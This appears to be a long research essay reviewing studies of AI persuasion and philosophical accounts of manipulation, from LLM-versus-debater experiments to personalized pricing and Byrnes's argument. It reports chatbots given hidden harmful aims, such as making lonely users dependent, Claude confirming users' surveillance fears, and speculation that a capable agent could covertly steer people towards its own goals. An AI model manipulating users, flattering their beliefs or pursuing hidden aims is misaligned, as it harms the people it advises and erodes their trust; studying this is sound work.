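Large language models have become better persuaders than people, but the experiments suggest that this is due more to how much they can say about a subject than to how well they know the listener. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies from before June 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but newer models have since outperformed people.

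In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models had instructions to supply information. The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how far ahead the AI was.

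| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters a record of how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, which persuaders rarely get. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

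The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds on each, while the AI had written about 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

If the AI had won because it understood each listener better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead, since someone who knows exactly what to say can often say it in 50 words. But the limit changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more.

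*Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI was much less effective when it tried to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade.

Cutting those conversations from about 1,200 words to 600 made no detectable difference. The limit that erased the AI's lead over debaters was much tighter, cutting its side of a typical conversation from roughly 1,900 words to 330. Extra information may stop helping past some point, but the results could also differ because persuasion works differently on conspiracy theories than on policy questions.

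A persuader's information can be wrong and still persuade. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Listeners who can't check a claim may be persuaded because the speaker seems knowledgeable. In the 2026 experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

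A persuader who knows the answer can also use that knowledge to mislead. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 1,242 people took part as quiz takers or persuaders. On the general-knowledge questions, persuaders had the right answers but no profile of the quiz taker, and had to argue for either the right or the wrong option on each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded quiz takers more often than human persuaders who could earn bonuses for succeeding. It raised quiz takers' scores when it argued for the right option and lowered them when it argued for the wrong one.

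These effects extend beyond what people say in surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

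### Learning how people respond

An agent can know facts about a person without being able to predict how they will react. Working out *D(b)*, the decision that would follow each possible breakfast, would be more useful to an agent than knowing Petrov's age and political views.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a simple version of such an agent. They trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in a task. A second program then learned, by trial and error, how to push those choices towards a target. This worked in three laboratory tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response, and making decisions with another player.

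The program made no arguments and did not need to know anyone's age or politics. It influenced people by controlling when their choices were rewarded, and it used a model of their behaviour to time those rewards. Without the model, it would have had to reward people more or less at random. This is early evidence that someone with modest control over a situation can influence people much more by learning how they respond. But the tasks were simple and repetitive, and people do not change their political opinions through tasks like these.

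Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's belief would change at each turn. From at least 12 possible replies, the model then selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points. For the open models, learning how people in general respond increased persuasiveness about five times as much as using facts about the individual. Selection also led the open models to make more factual claims, so part of what the selecting model learned may simply be that factual claims are persuasive.

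Forecasts about individuals are still fairly weak. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several leading models could predict how far people's beliefs had moved during conversations with a chatbot. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Even at 0.5, the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change, and others too little.

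### Hidden aims

Shen and colleagues' experiment, PUPPET, mainly studied chatbots with aims hidden from the user. The 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, careers and investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. In others, it had a hidden aim that would benefit the user, or no hidden aim. The chatbot had a personal profile of some users but not others. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

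Existing tools for detecting manipulative language failed to predict how much people's beliefs had changed. Counting manipulative tactics in a conversation is therefore a poor way to measure the chatbot's influence, since an obvious appeal to guilt can have no effect and a bland reply can change someone's mind.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on hidden persuasion over a longer period. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

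Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The gap is smaller when measured in standard deviations of participants' opinions (0.034 against 0.36), but the open conversation still had more than ten times the effect.

This doesn't mean that secrecy made the arguments weaker, because the two chatbots had very different opportunities to persuade. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails gives a covert persuader few natural openings to discuss economic policy, while the open persuader had a whole conversation on the subject. The effect of the open conversation may also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained after a month.

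*Just the Facts* comes closer to isolating the effect of openness. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. Once people are in a conversation, it seems they can be persuaded even if they know its purpose.

Getting people into the conversation is harder. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK saw persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. People in the UK were also less willing to take part, though the drop in the US was small enough to be due to chance. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the political danger.

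A hidden aim can have more effect when the conversation is already about the right topic. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which people discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, with chatbots secretly given liberal or conservative instructions. The researchers picked these topics because few people would have firm views on them. Shen and colleagues also mention work by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Adding explicit psychological tactics made the chatbots only slightly more effective. People who ask for advice on a decision have already raised the topic and are paying attention, whereas the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial had to wait for both.

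### Reconciling the results

Personal information seems to have helped most when the persuader's messages had to be short. GPT-4 had one or two sentences for each stage of a debate, the chatbot in the headset experiment had at most two sentences per turn, and the donation appeals had 280 characters. A persuader with room for only one argument gains a lot by choosing the right one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, one model made more than 25 factual claims in a typical conversation when instructed to supply information, and at least one of that many claims is likely to work on almost anybody.

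This is a conjecture, and chance could explain the pattern instead. The debate and headset experiments were much smaller than the political one, and the donation study found a gain from personalization in only one of two attempts. An experiment could test the idea by varying message length and personal data separately.

Access to the listener seems to matter more than knowledge about them. In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through a conversation, so every persuader had the listener's attention, whatever it knew about them. In the eight-week trial, the covert chatbot already knew which view to argue against, but it had few chances to do so. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Limited access to people's attention is one possible reason.

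### What the experiments cannot show about more capable agents

The estimate of 0.43 points comes from models available by May 2025, which had at most some demographic facts, a rating and a few sentences from the listener. An agent with years of someone's messages might predict that person's reactions much better. But better predictions would hardly help the agent persuade people if they all respond to the same arguments in roughly the same way. The campaigner with two arguments could gain only 2 points from perfect knowledge of the voters.

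But how much perfect knowledge helps depends on which arguments a persuader can think of. Suppose another campaigner has ten arguments, each of which moves a different tenth of the voters by 40 points and everyone else by 2. Choosing an argument at random moves voters by 5.8 points on average, while knowing which argument suits each voter lets the campaigner move them all by 40. Nobody knows whether arguments like these exist. A more capable agent might find some, and experiments with today's models can't rule that out. There may also be a limit to how far any argument can move a person on a given subject, in which case better prediction would soon stop helping.

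The persuaders in these experiments also had very little freedom. The researchers chose the topic, the listener and the moment, and except in the laboratory tasks, the persuaders could use only words. A capable agent with its own aim could wait until someone was tired or frightened, look for the one official whose decision mattered, or work through people the target already trusted. If it also controlled prices or options, it might not have to persuade anyone.

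Ethical limits prevent researchers from testing the most worrying cases. Wei and colleagues used everyday opinions for their hidden sensing and avoided personal decisions about health, money and safety. No ethics committee would let an AI spend a year gaining someone's trust to persuade them to hand over their savings. For a more capable agent, knowing a person well might matter most in such cases.

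## What is observed among people and in systems in use

Outside the laboratory, people spend years getting to know one another, companies collect data on their customers, and many people confide in chatbots. At work, the people who know the most about others often seem to have the least power. We might expect the opposite if knowing others gave an agent power over them.

### Who studies whom

In 1993 the psychologist Susan Fiske argued that people pay most attention to those above them in a hierarchy. Secretaries know more about their bosses than their bosses know about them, because a boss's mood can determine how a secretary's day goes. Powerful people have less need to understand their subordinates, and often have too many to study closely, so they rely more on stereotypes.

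Experiments by Adam Galinsky and colleagues in 2006 suggested that merely feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In one, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. They then imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend didn't.

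The students then rated how sincere the friend would find the message. The average rating was 3.74 among those who had recalled having power and 4.84 among the others. The first group therefore seemed more inclined to assume that the friend knew what they knew. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, which psychologists would call fairly large, but with so few students the plausible range ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

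Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated this experiment with 2,969 people and did not find the effect. The two groups' averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations. The team had asked the original researchers for advice beforehand, so mistakes in copying the procedure are unlikely to explain the different result.

In another of the 2006 experiments, people drew a letter E on their foreheads so that either they or someone facing them could read it. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated this in person and tried a version online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (plausible range 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no difference.

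Galinsky and others have since suggested that such results vary because the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes (*Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017). Someone who struggles to think of a time when they were in charge may not feel powerful afterward. Ebersole and colleagues found that the length of people's accounts made no difference, but length is only a rough guide to how easily a memory came.

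The evidence that feeling powerful makes people less perceptive is therefore weak. But writing about power for a few minutes is different from having it, and none of these experiments tested whether employees study their bosses. Fiske's explanation depends on what people need to know, so it could be right even if feelings of power have no effect.

If this explanation is right, a lack of power leads people to learn about others, but what they learn doesn't usually reverse who has power. A secretary gains by knowing the right moment to ask for a pay rise, but the boss still decides whether to give it. In *Losing Touch*, an article about the 2006 experiments, Wadhera compares power to acceleration and perspective-taking to steering. By that comparison, someone who understands others but lacks power can steer but not accelerate.

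### Do manipulative people read minds better?

In psychology, Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines cynicism about others with a willingness to deceive and exploit them. If manipulation depended mainly on understanding people, we would expect those high in this trait to understand others unusually well.

*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of Machiavellianism and two related traits, with 5,328 participants. Machiavellianism correlated at −0.09 with cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) and at −0.29 with affective empathy (sharing their feelings). The first correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Machiavellians thus described themselves as understanding others about as well as most people do, but as less moved by what others feel.

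Most of these studies relied on people's ratings of their own empathy. Shukla and Upadhyay cite earlier evidence that such ratings reflect how much people want to empathize more than how well they can. Tests of actual skill have given mixed results. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* (2013) describes one study of adults that found no link between Machiavellianism and mind-reading, another in which Machiavellians did worse, and several suggesting they were excellent at it. The evidence is clearer for psychopathic traits, which overlap with Machiavellianism. In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more of these traits did worse on mind-reading tasks.

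Manipulative people don't reliably do better at work either. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism tended to do their jobs worse. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, reports on a later analysis with over half a million participants. Followers often saw Machiavellian leaders as abusive and manipulative, but organizations didn't consistently reward or penalize these leaders.

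So wanting to manipulate people and being able to read them seem largely separate. A successful con artist presumably needs both, but these studies describe averages, and such people may be too rare to affect them.

### Thoughts and feelings in negotiation

Understanding the other side seems to help in negotiations. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) reported three studies that separated perspective-taking (working out how the other person sees things) from empathy (connecting with them emotionally). They compared people who were naturally better or worse at each, and ran experiments that encouraged one or the other.

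Perspective-takers were better at finding hidden agreements. For example, a buyer may be unable to afford the lowest price a seller will accept, but the seller might take less if the buyer also offers a job. Perspective-takers also did better at increasing the total value of a deal and at securing a share of it for themselves. Empathy helped much less, and sometimes made people less likely to find a deal or reduced their profit.

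The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* describes later laboratory tests by Gilin, Maddux, Carpenter and Galinsky. They concluded that perspective-taking works better when success depends on reading an opponent's strategy. Empathy, which is more about connection, can work better in other competitive situations.

Galinsky also led the 2006 experiments on power that failed to replicate, so large independent replications of the negotiation studies would be valuable. If the results hold, they fit the idea that understanding others gives an agent power only when it also has a way to influence them. Each negotiator has something the other wants and can walk away, so a negotiator who understands the other side can use that understanding immediately. Part of the gain comes from deals that both sides prefer, and that part is not power over anyone.

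### A seller that learned what its customers would pay

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra tested personalized prices in two field experiments with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. They studied small businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees, which could subscribe for $99 a month to find candidates for their vacancies.

In the first experiment, in 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 potential customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little. Dubé and Misra then used customers' answers to registration questions, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer, to build a statistical model that predicted how each customer would respond to a price.

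The second experiment tested the model on new customers. ZipRecruiter showed some of them the old price, some a single higher price of $249, and some a personalized price of up to $499.

| | $99 for everyone | $249 for everyone | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who subscribed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Monthly revenue per potential customer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

ZipRecruiter gained about $15 per potential customer by raising its price from $99 to $249. Personalizing the price then added less than $4, and a gain that size had about a 7% probability of arising by chance. ZipRecruiter therefore gained about four times as much from learning how customers in general respond to prices as from learning about each one. It could use both kinds of knowledge only because it set the price and expected no competitor to undercut it.

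Who gained and who lost depends on what we compare personalized prices with. No customer in the second experiment paid less than the original $99. But Dubé and Misra point out that a company learning about its market would have raised its price even without personalizing it, and they estimate that the most profitable single price was $327. Their model's personalized prices were lower than that for 63% of customers. These customers tended to be smaller businesses and those that offered their employees fewer benefits.

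The losers lost more in total than the winners gained. At $327, the buyers' estimated gain, which economists call consumer surplus, was about $95 per potential customer. With personalized prices and no upper limit, it fell 25%, to about $71, because the model's recommended prices reached thousands of dollars for some customers. The $499 cap, which management wanted partly to avoid annoying customers, kept the surplus at about $93. That was 11% below the surplus at $249, the standard price ZipRecruiter adopted.

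These surplus figures come from the model, since nobody can directly observe what a subscription is worth to a business. In further simulations, Dubé and Misra limited the kinds of customer data the company could use to set prices. Some of these limits left customers with even less surplus than full personalization did, much as the two lists of buyers in the pricing model had opposite effects.

ZipRecruiter may also be unusual in how much it could learn from a registration form. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that tailoring prices to demographics alone could raise Netflix's profits by only 0.8%.

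### What people hand over to a chatbot

Some people talk to a chatbot for hours about their marriages, illnesses and fears, whereas a seller asks only a few questions before quoting a price. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated and summarized the conversations.

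The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They mostly counted conversations that could lead to this, because a single transcript seldom shows what someone values or does next. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor who, whether or not harm follows, controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands the illness.

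Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in severe form in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases. Risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

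Actual harm was harder to find. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgements.

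When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, and rarely by inventing facts. It sometimes told people who thought they were under surveillance that their fears were "CONFIRMED". Agreeing with someone takes very little knowledge of them beyond what they have just said. The study didn't measure how much Claude knew about each user, so it can't show whether knowing more would have made the problem worse.

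In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

If developers train chatbots to earn good ratings, they may encourage disempowering replies without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that developers use to score a chatbot's replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies that the model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

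Heavy reliance can also give a chatbot influence that nobody intended. Some users asked for instructions before almost everything they did, including "should I shower or eat first". By Dahl's measure, a chatbot has a great deal of influence over someone who does whatever it suggests, even if it has no preference about what they do. It needs no special insight, because the user has already decided to follow its advice. If its developer or someone else later gave it an aim, that existing influence could be used to pursue it.

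The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. But the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Cause, effect and influence that nobody notices

ZipRecruiter got much of its knowledge by using power it already had, as did the father who brought up his daughter to want the career he chose for her. It could show thousands of businesses different prices and record who paid, which an outsider with the same statistical skill could not have done. The company behind a popular chatbot is in a similar position, because millions of people tell its product things they wouldn't tell a stranger.

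Having little power may lead people to learn more about those who have it, which can hide the benefit of that knowledge. Suppose clerks study their boss because they depend on him, and understanding him helps them get the holidays they want. A comparison of clerks with bosses would show that the people with the most insight have the least power. To measure the benefit of insight, we would have to compare clerks who understand the boss with otherwise similar clerks who don't.

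Observation also tends to miss influence that works well. Sharma and colleagues could identify actions that went against users' values mainly when users came back and expressed regret, and they think their figures are probably underestimates. Most users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still held them. If two chatbots each talked 1,000 people into a bad decision, and 200 people complained about the clumsy one but only five about the subtle one, a count of complaints would make the clumsy one look 40 times worse. Studies of Machiavellian leaders have a similar weakness if they rely on followers' opinions, because followers can't report manipulation they haven't noticed.

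Random assignment can reveal influence that the people affected never notice. ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, so most customers couldn't know that others saw different ones, but the company could compare the randomly assigned groups and see how much more it earned. A chatbot company could use the same method to measure how much its product changes what users believe or do, even if no user complained.

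## Whether influence can be free of manipulation

Experiments that randomly assign people to groups can measure how much a chatbot changes what its users believe or do, but not whether it manipulated them. Armstrong's butler example makes it seem that an agent that knows people well enough can't avoid manipulating them.

### The butler's problem

The butler in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* has to feed Petrov or let him go hungry, and it knows what he would decide in each case. Serving nothing also leads to a particular decision, *D*(nothing), so whatever the butler does, it knowingly settles what Petrov will decide.

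This shows that a well-informed butler can't avoid influencing Petrov. To show that it can't avoid manipulating him, we would also need to assume that anyone who knowingly settles another person's decision manipulates them. But the server in the earlier example knows that eggs will start a war and serves them only because Petrov likes them, which isn't manipulation.

Gillis (2016), in *Manipulation As Withholding*, gives a more everyday case, drawn from being a confidant at school. Suppose two friends have each told you in secret that they like the other, and you have promised not to meddle. Whenever you decide whom to invite somewhere, you change how likely they are to get together. Gillis concludes that you are in control whether or not you want to be. But if you decided by tossing a coin, you would still influence your friends without steering them.

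### An adviser and some blue shoes

To think about manipulation, one reader of Armstrong's post imagined someone asking for help buying shoes. Suppose a man wants shoes for work, and the shop assistant earns more commission on blue pairs. She makes up a claim that everyone in offices is wearing blue this year, and he buys a blue pair. Most definitions of manipulation cover this case, but they differ once we change what she does.

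According to one popular idea, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, but it is hard to say how completely it must do so. If the influence has to leave reasoning out altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the adviser could flatter the man or make him feel guilty without manipulating him, because he still thinks about what to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition excludes nearly all everyday tactics. A definition that counts any influence other than reasons and evidence includes too much. The adviser may wear a smart suit so that customers trust her, much as people dress up for a job interview, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept what others tell them without thinking it over. If the adviser truthfully says that a pair is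 waterproof and the man takes her word for it, she hasn't manipulated him.

Noggle has instead defended an account based on trickery, in which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. The invented fashion fits this account well. But suppose the adviser tells no lies and pesters the man, bringing out box after box and sighing when he hesitates, until he buys the blue pair to get away. He doesn't seem to be wrong about the shoes or about her. Noggle later reworded the account in terms of mistakes, mainly to deal with this kind of pressure. Theorists who favour trickery accounts also disagree about whose standards decide what is faulty. If the adviser sincerely believes that blue shoes bring luck and tells him so, she gives him a bad reason without thinking it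 is bad.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Pestering is a problem for this definition too, because the man knows that the adviser is pestering him. Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still feel drawn to the house. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the job of preventing manipulation falls partly on its victims, when it would be better to regulate manipulators.

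Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are careless about reasons. They want to have some effect on a person, and they don't choose their method in order to show that person good reasons. The adviser wants to sell blue shoes and will say whatever works. (Klenk now calls this indifference, but it is almost the opposite of the indifference Armstrong wants. Klenk's manipulator cares about the effect and not about the reasons, while Armstrong's system gives the effect no weight.)

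This covers lies, cookies and pestering, but it also seems to cover the smart suit, which gives the man no information about the shoes. It may also miss people who manipulate others into taking good reasons seriously. If the man's old shoes really are damaging his knees and he won't listen, the adviser might invent a story about a customer who ended up in a wheelchair. This still looks like manipulation, even though she chose the story to make him take a good reason seriously.

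Gillis defines manipulation as withholding information to constrain someone's choices. By this definition, an adviser who has one argument for blue and another for black but gives only the first is manipulating. So is a liar, who withholds the fact that the statement is a lie. Gillis's remedy is to tell people everything that might be relevant to them. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly suggested that the butler could explain the effect of breakfast so that Petrov could resist it if he wanted to.

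But the adviser who pesters the man withholds nothing. She could even tell him that pestering works on most customers, then keep pestering him. Withholding can also be harmless. Suppose the man's wife has secretly bought him black shoes for his birthday and asks the adviser to steer him towards another colour. The adviser hides this from him to constrain his choice, but few people in his position would mind once they found out.

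Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine several of these ideas into a definition for AI systems that act only through text. A system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty state of mind.
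- The person was under pressure, because the system attached a cost to not doing what it said.

A response benefits the system if it helps the system do better by its own objective. This excludes mere errors, from which the system gains nothing. Suppose a chatbot trained to earn high ratings tells the man a joke about shoes. The joke makes him briefly believe something false, and he laughs and gives the chatbot five stars. By this definition, the chatbot has manipulated him. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it also covers moving stories and plot twists, but they would rather know about all such cases for the sake of safety. Klenk objects that a combined definition makes it unclear what designers should do. For example, a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but not with pressure.

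The reader who brought up shoes looked at results instead of methods. With good advice, the colour the man buys usually depends on the colour he first wanted, because he can act on what he wants. If he ends up with blue whatever he first wanted, somebody has probably manipulated him.

Another reader replied that a shop might truthfully say it has only blue shoes in stock. The test can also miss manipulation. If we looked only at colour, an adviser who flatters every customer into buying the most expensive pair in his favourite colour would pass. We also have to judge what the man would otherwise have bought, and a third reader worried that a manipulator could distort that judgement too. The reader who proposed the test answered that it was a helpful way of thinking about manipulation, not a watertight definition.

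None of these definitions fits every case, but nearly all of them allow for influence that isn't manipulation. Suppose the adviser asks the man what he needs the shoes for, tells him truthfully how the pairs compare, mentions that she earns more on blue ones, and leaves him to think. He may well change his mind because of her, but this could count as manipulation only under the loosest version of the bypassing idea. So the butler's argument doesn't show that manipulation is unavoidable, at least in ordinary cases.

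### Whether a machine has to intend it

Some online shops let software choose their page designs. The software shows visitors different versions and keeps whichever sells most. The winning version might include a countdown clock that isn't tied to a real deadline, even though the owner never asked for a clock and the software only counts sales. Klenk uses a case like this to argue against accounts of manipulation that require an intention to trick, because nobody in the case intended to trick anyone.

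Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training, though it may never learn how. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and this implies nothing about whether it has a mind like ours. One of the authors, Henry Ashton, has proposed a stricter definition inspired by criminal law. A system intends a result if:

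- it could have acted differently
- it can observe whether the result occurs
- it foresees that its action will cause the result
- it benefits from the result

The shop's software clearly meets all of these conditions except possibly foresight. It has a tally of past sales, but it is debatable whether that amounts to foreseeing the next one.

Intent may matter in law, because the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques only if someone uses them "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman, favours a definition of intent like that of Carroll and colleagues, which separates systematic manipulation from accidents. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that we can also attribute intent to a system based on its designers' aims, its purpose or its foreseeable effects. Attributing intent is harder when a system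 has learned to do things its designers didn't plan. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving intent out of their definition.

Another approach is to test how a system behaves. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. If eggs rather than porridge would keep Petrov silent, a butler that wanted silence would switch to eggs, while one that followed the menu would keep serving porridge. Engineers could test software similarly without first deciding whether it has intentions.

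However, this test detects every kind of steering, including the kind we want. It would show that a good teacher steers her pupils, because she would switch from words to diagrams if they began to learn more from diagrams. A machine can manipulate people without intending to in the human sense, but showing that it steers them doesn't prove that it manipulates them.

### Byrnes's argument

We might say that the teacher gives counsel and the shoe adviser manipulates. Byrnes, as we saw, thinks that this line fades as one agent gets better at modelling another. The full argument, which Byrnes set out in 2026 in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, goes roughly like this:

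1. To decide who was behind an action, we trace its causes back until we reach somebody's will, and we stop there. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob.
2. We stop at a person's will because it seems to have no causes of its own. When we learn of some, the will seems less free. Someone who knows that an empty stomach releases a hormone that causes hunger may feel a little like the hormone's puppet.
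3. An agent that models people well enough can see the causes of all their desires, including the deepest.
4. Such an agent has no natural place to stop tracing. It can't use this method to tell whether a choice came from the person or from its own influence.

Byrnes compares such an agent to someone balancing a pile of rocks. A person can push the rocks around without thinking about the consequences, but it makes no sense to talk of letting the rocks fulfil themselves.

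This is a good argument against tracing choices back to a will that has no causes, but most of the definitions we applied to the shoe shop example don't rely on one. Even if the adviser could predict the man perfectly, she would still have lied to him, kept something from him, or said whatever would sell the shoes. Better knowledge of him might even make manipulation easier to identify, because she would know exactly which false beliefs she was giving him.

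The argument is stronger when people haven't settled what they want. Suppose the adviser knows that the man will buy black shoes if she talks about durability first and blue shoes if she talks about comfort first. Everything she would say about either is true and relevant, but she has to start with one. She can't start with whichever matters more to him, because that depends on which he hears about first. Nobody would blame an adviser who couldn't foresee this for the order she used. An adviser who can foresee it is choosing his shoes whichever she starts with, and she can't decide where to start just by being honest. The choice hardly matters for shoes, but it could matter a great deal if an AI were advising people about what sort of future to want.

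We might try to solve this by comparing how a person turns out with how they would have turned out otherwise. One proposal would penalize an AI for any difference between people's values and what those values would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want, so the AI would have a reason to withhold them. We could instead use what people would conclude if they could reflect for an unlimited time as the comparison. Byrnes takes this more seriously but isn't sure there is a definite answer, since a person with infinite time to think might go mad.

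Byrnes is also pessimistic because people who become good at shaping others' desires mostly make full use of the skill, and call it inspiration or leadership. The title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* similarly uses a more appealing word than "manipulate". An AI with a rule against manipulation but a strong goal of its own might gradually shift people's norms towards that goal, and classify each step as helpful counsel.

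### Three replies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that every capable mind may need some form of non-manipulation inside itself. Intelligent systems solve hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the parts working on others. If parts did this all the time, the system would never solve anything complicated. So a general intelligence that works must have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would tend to arrive at the same method. He admits that we can't tell from this argument what the method is.

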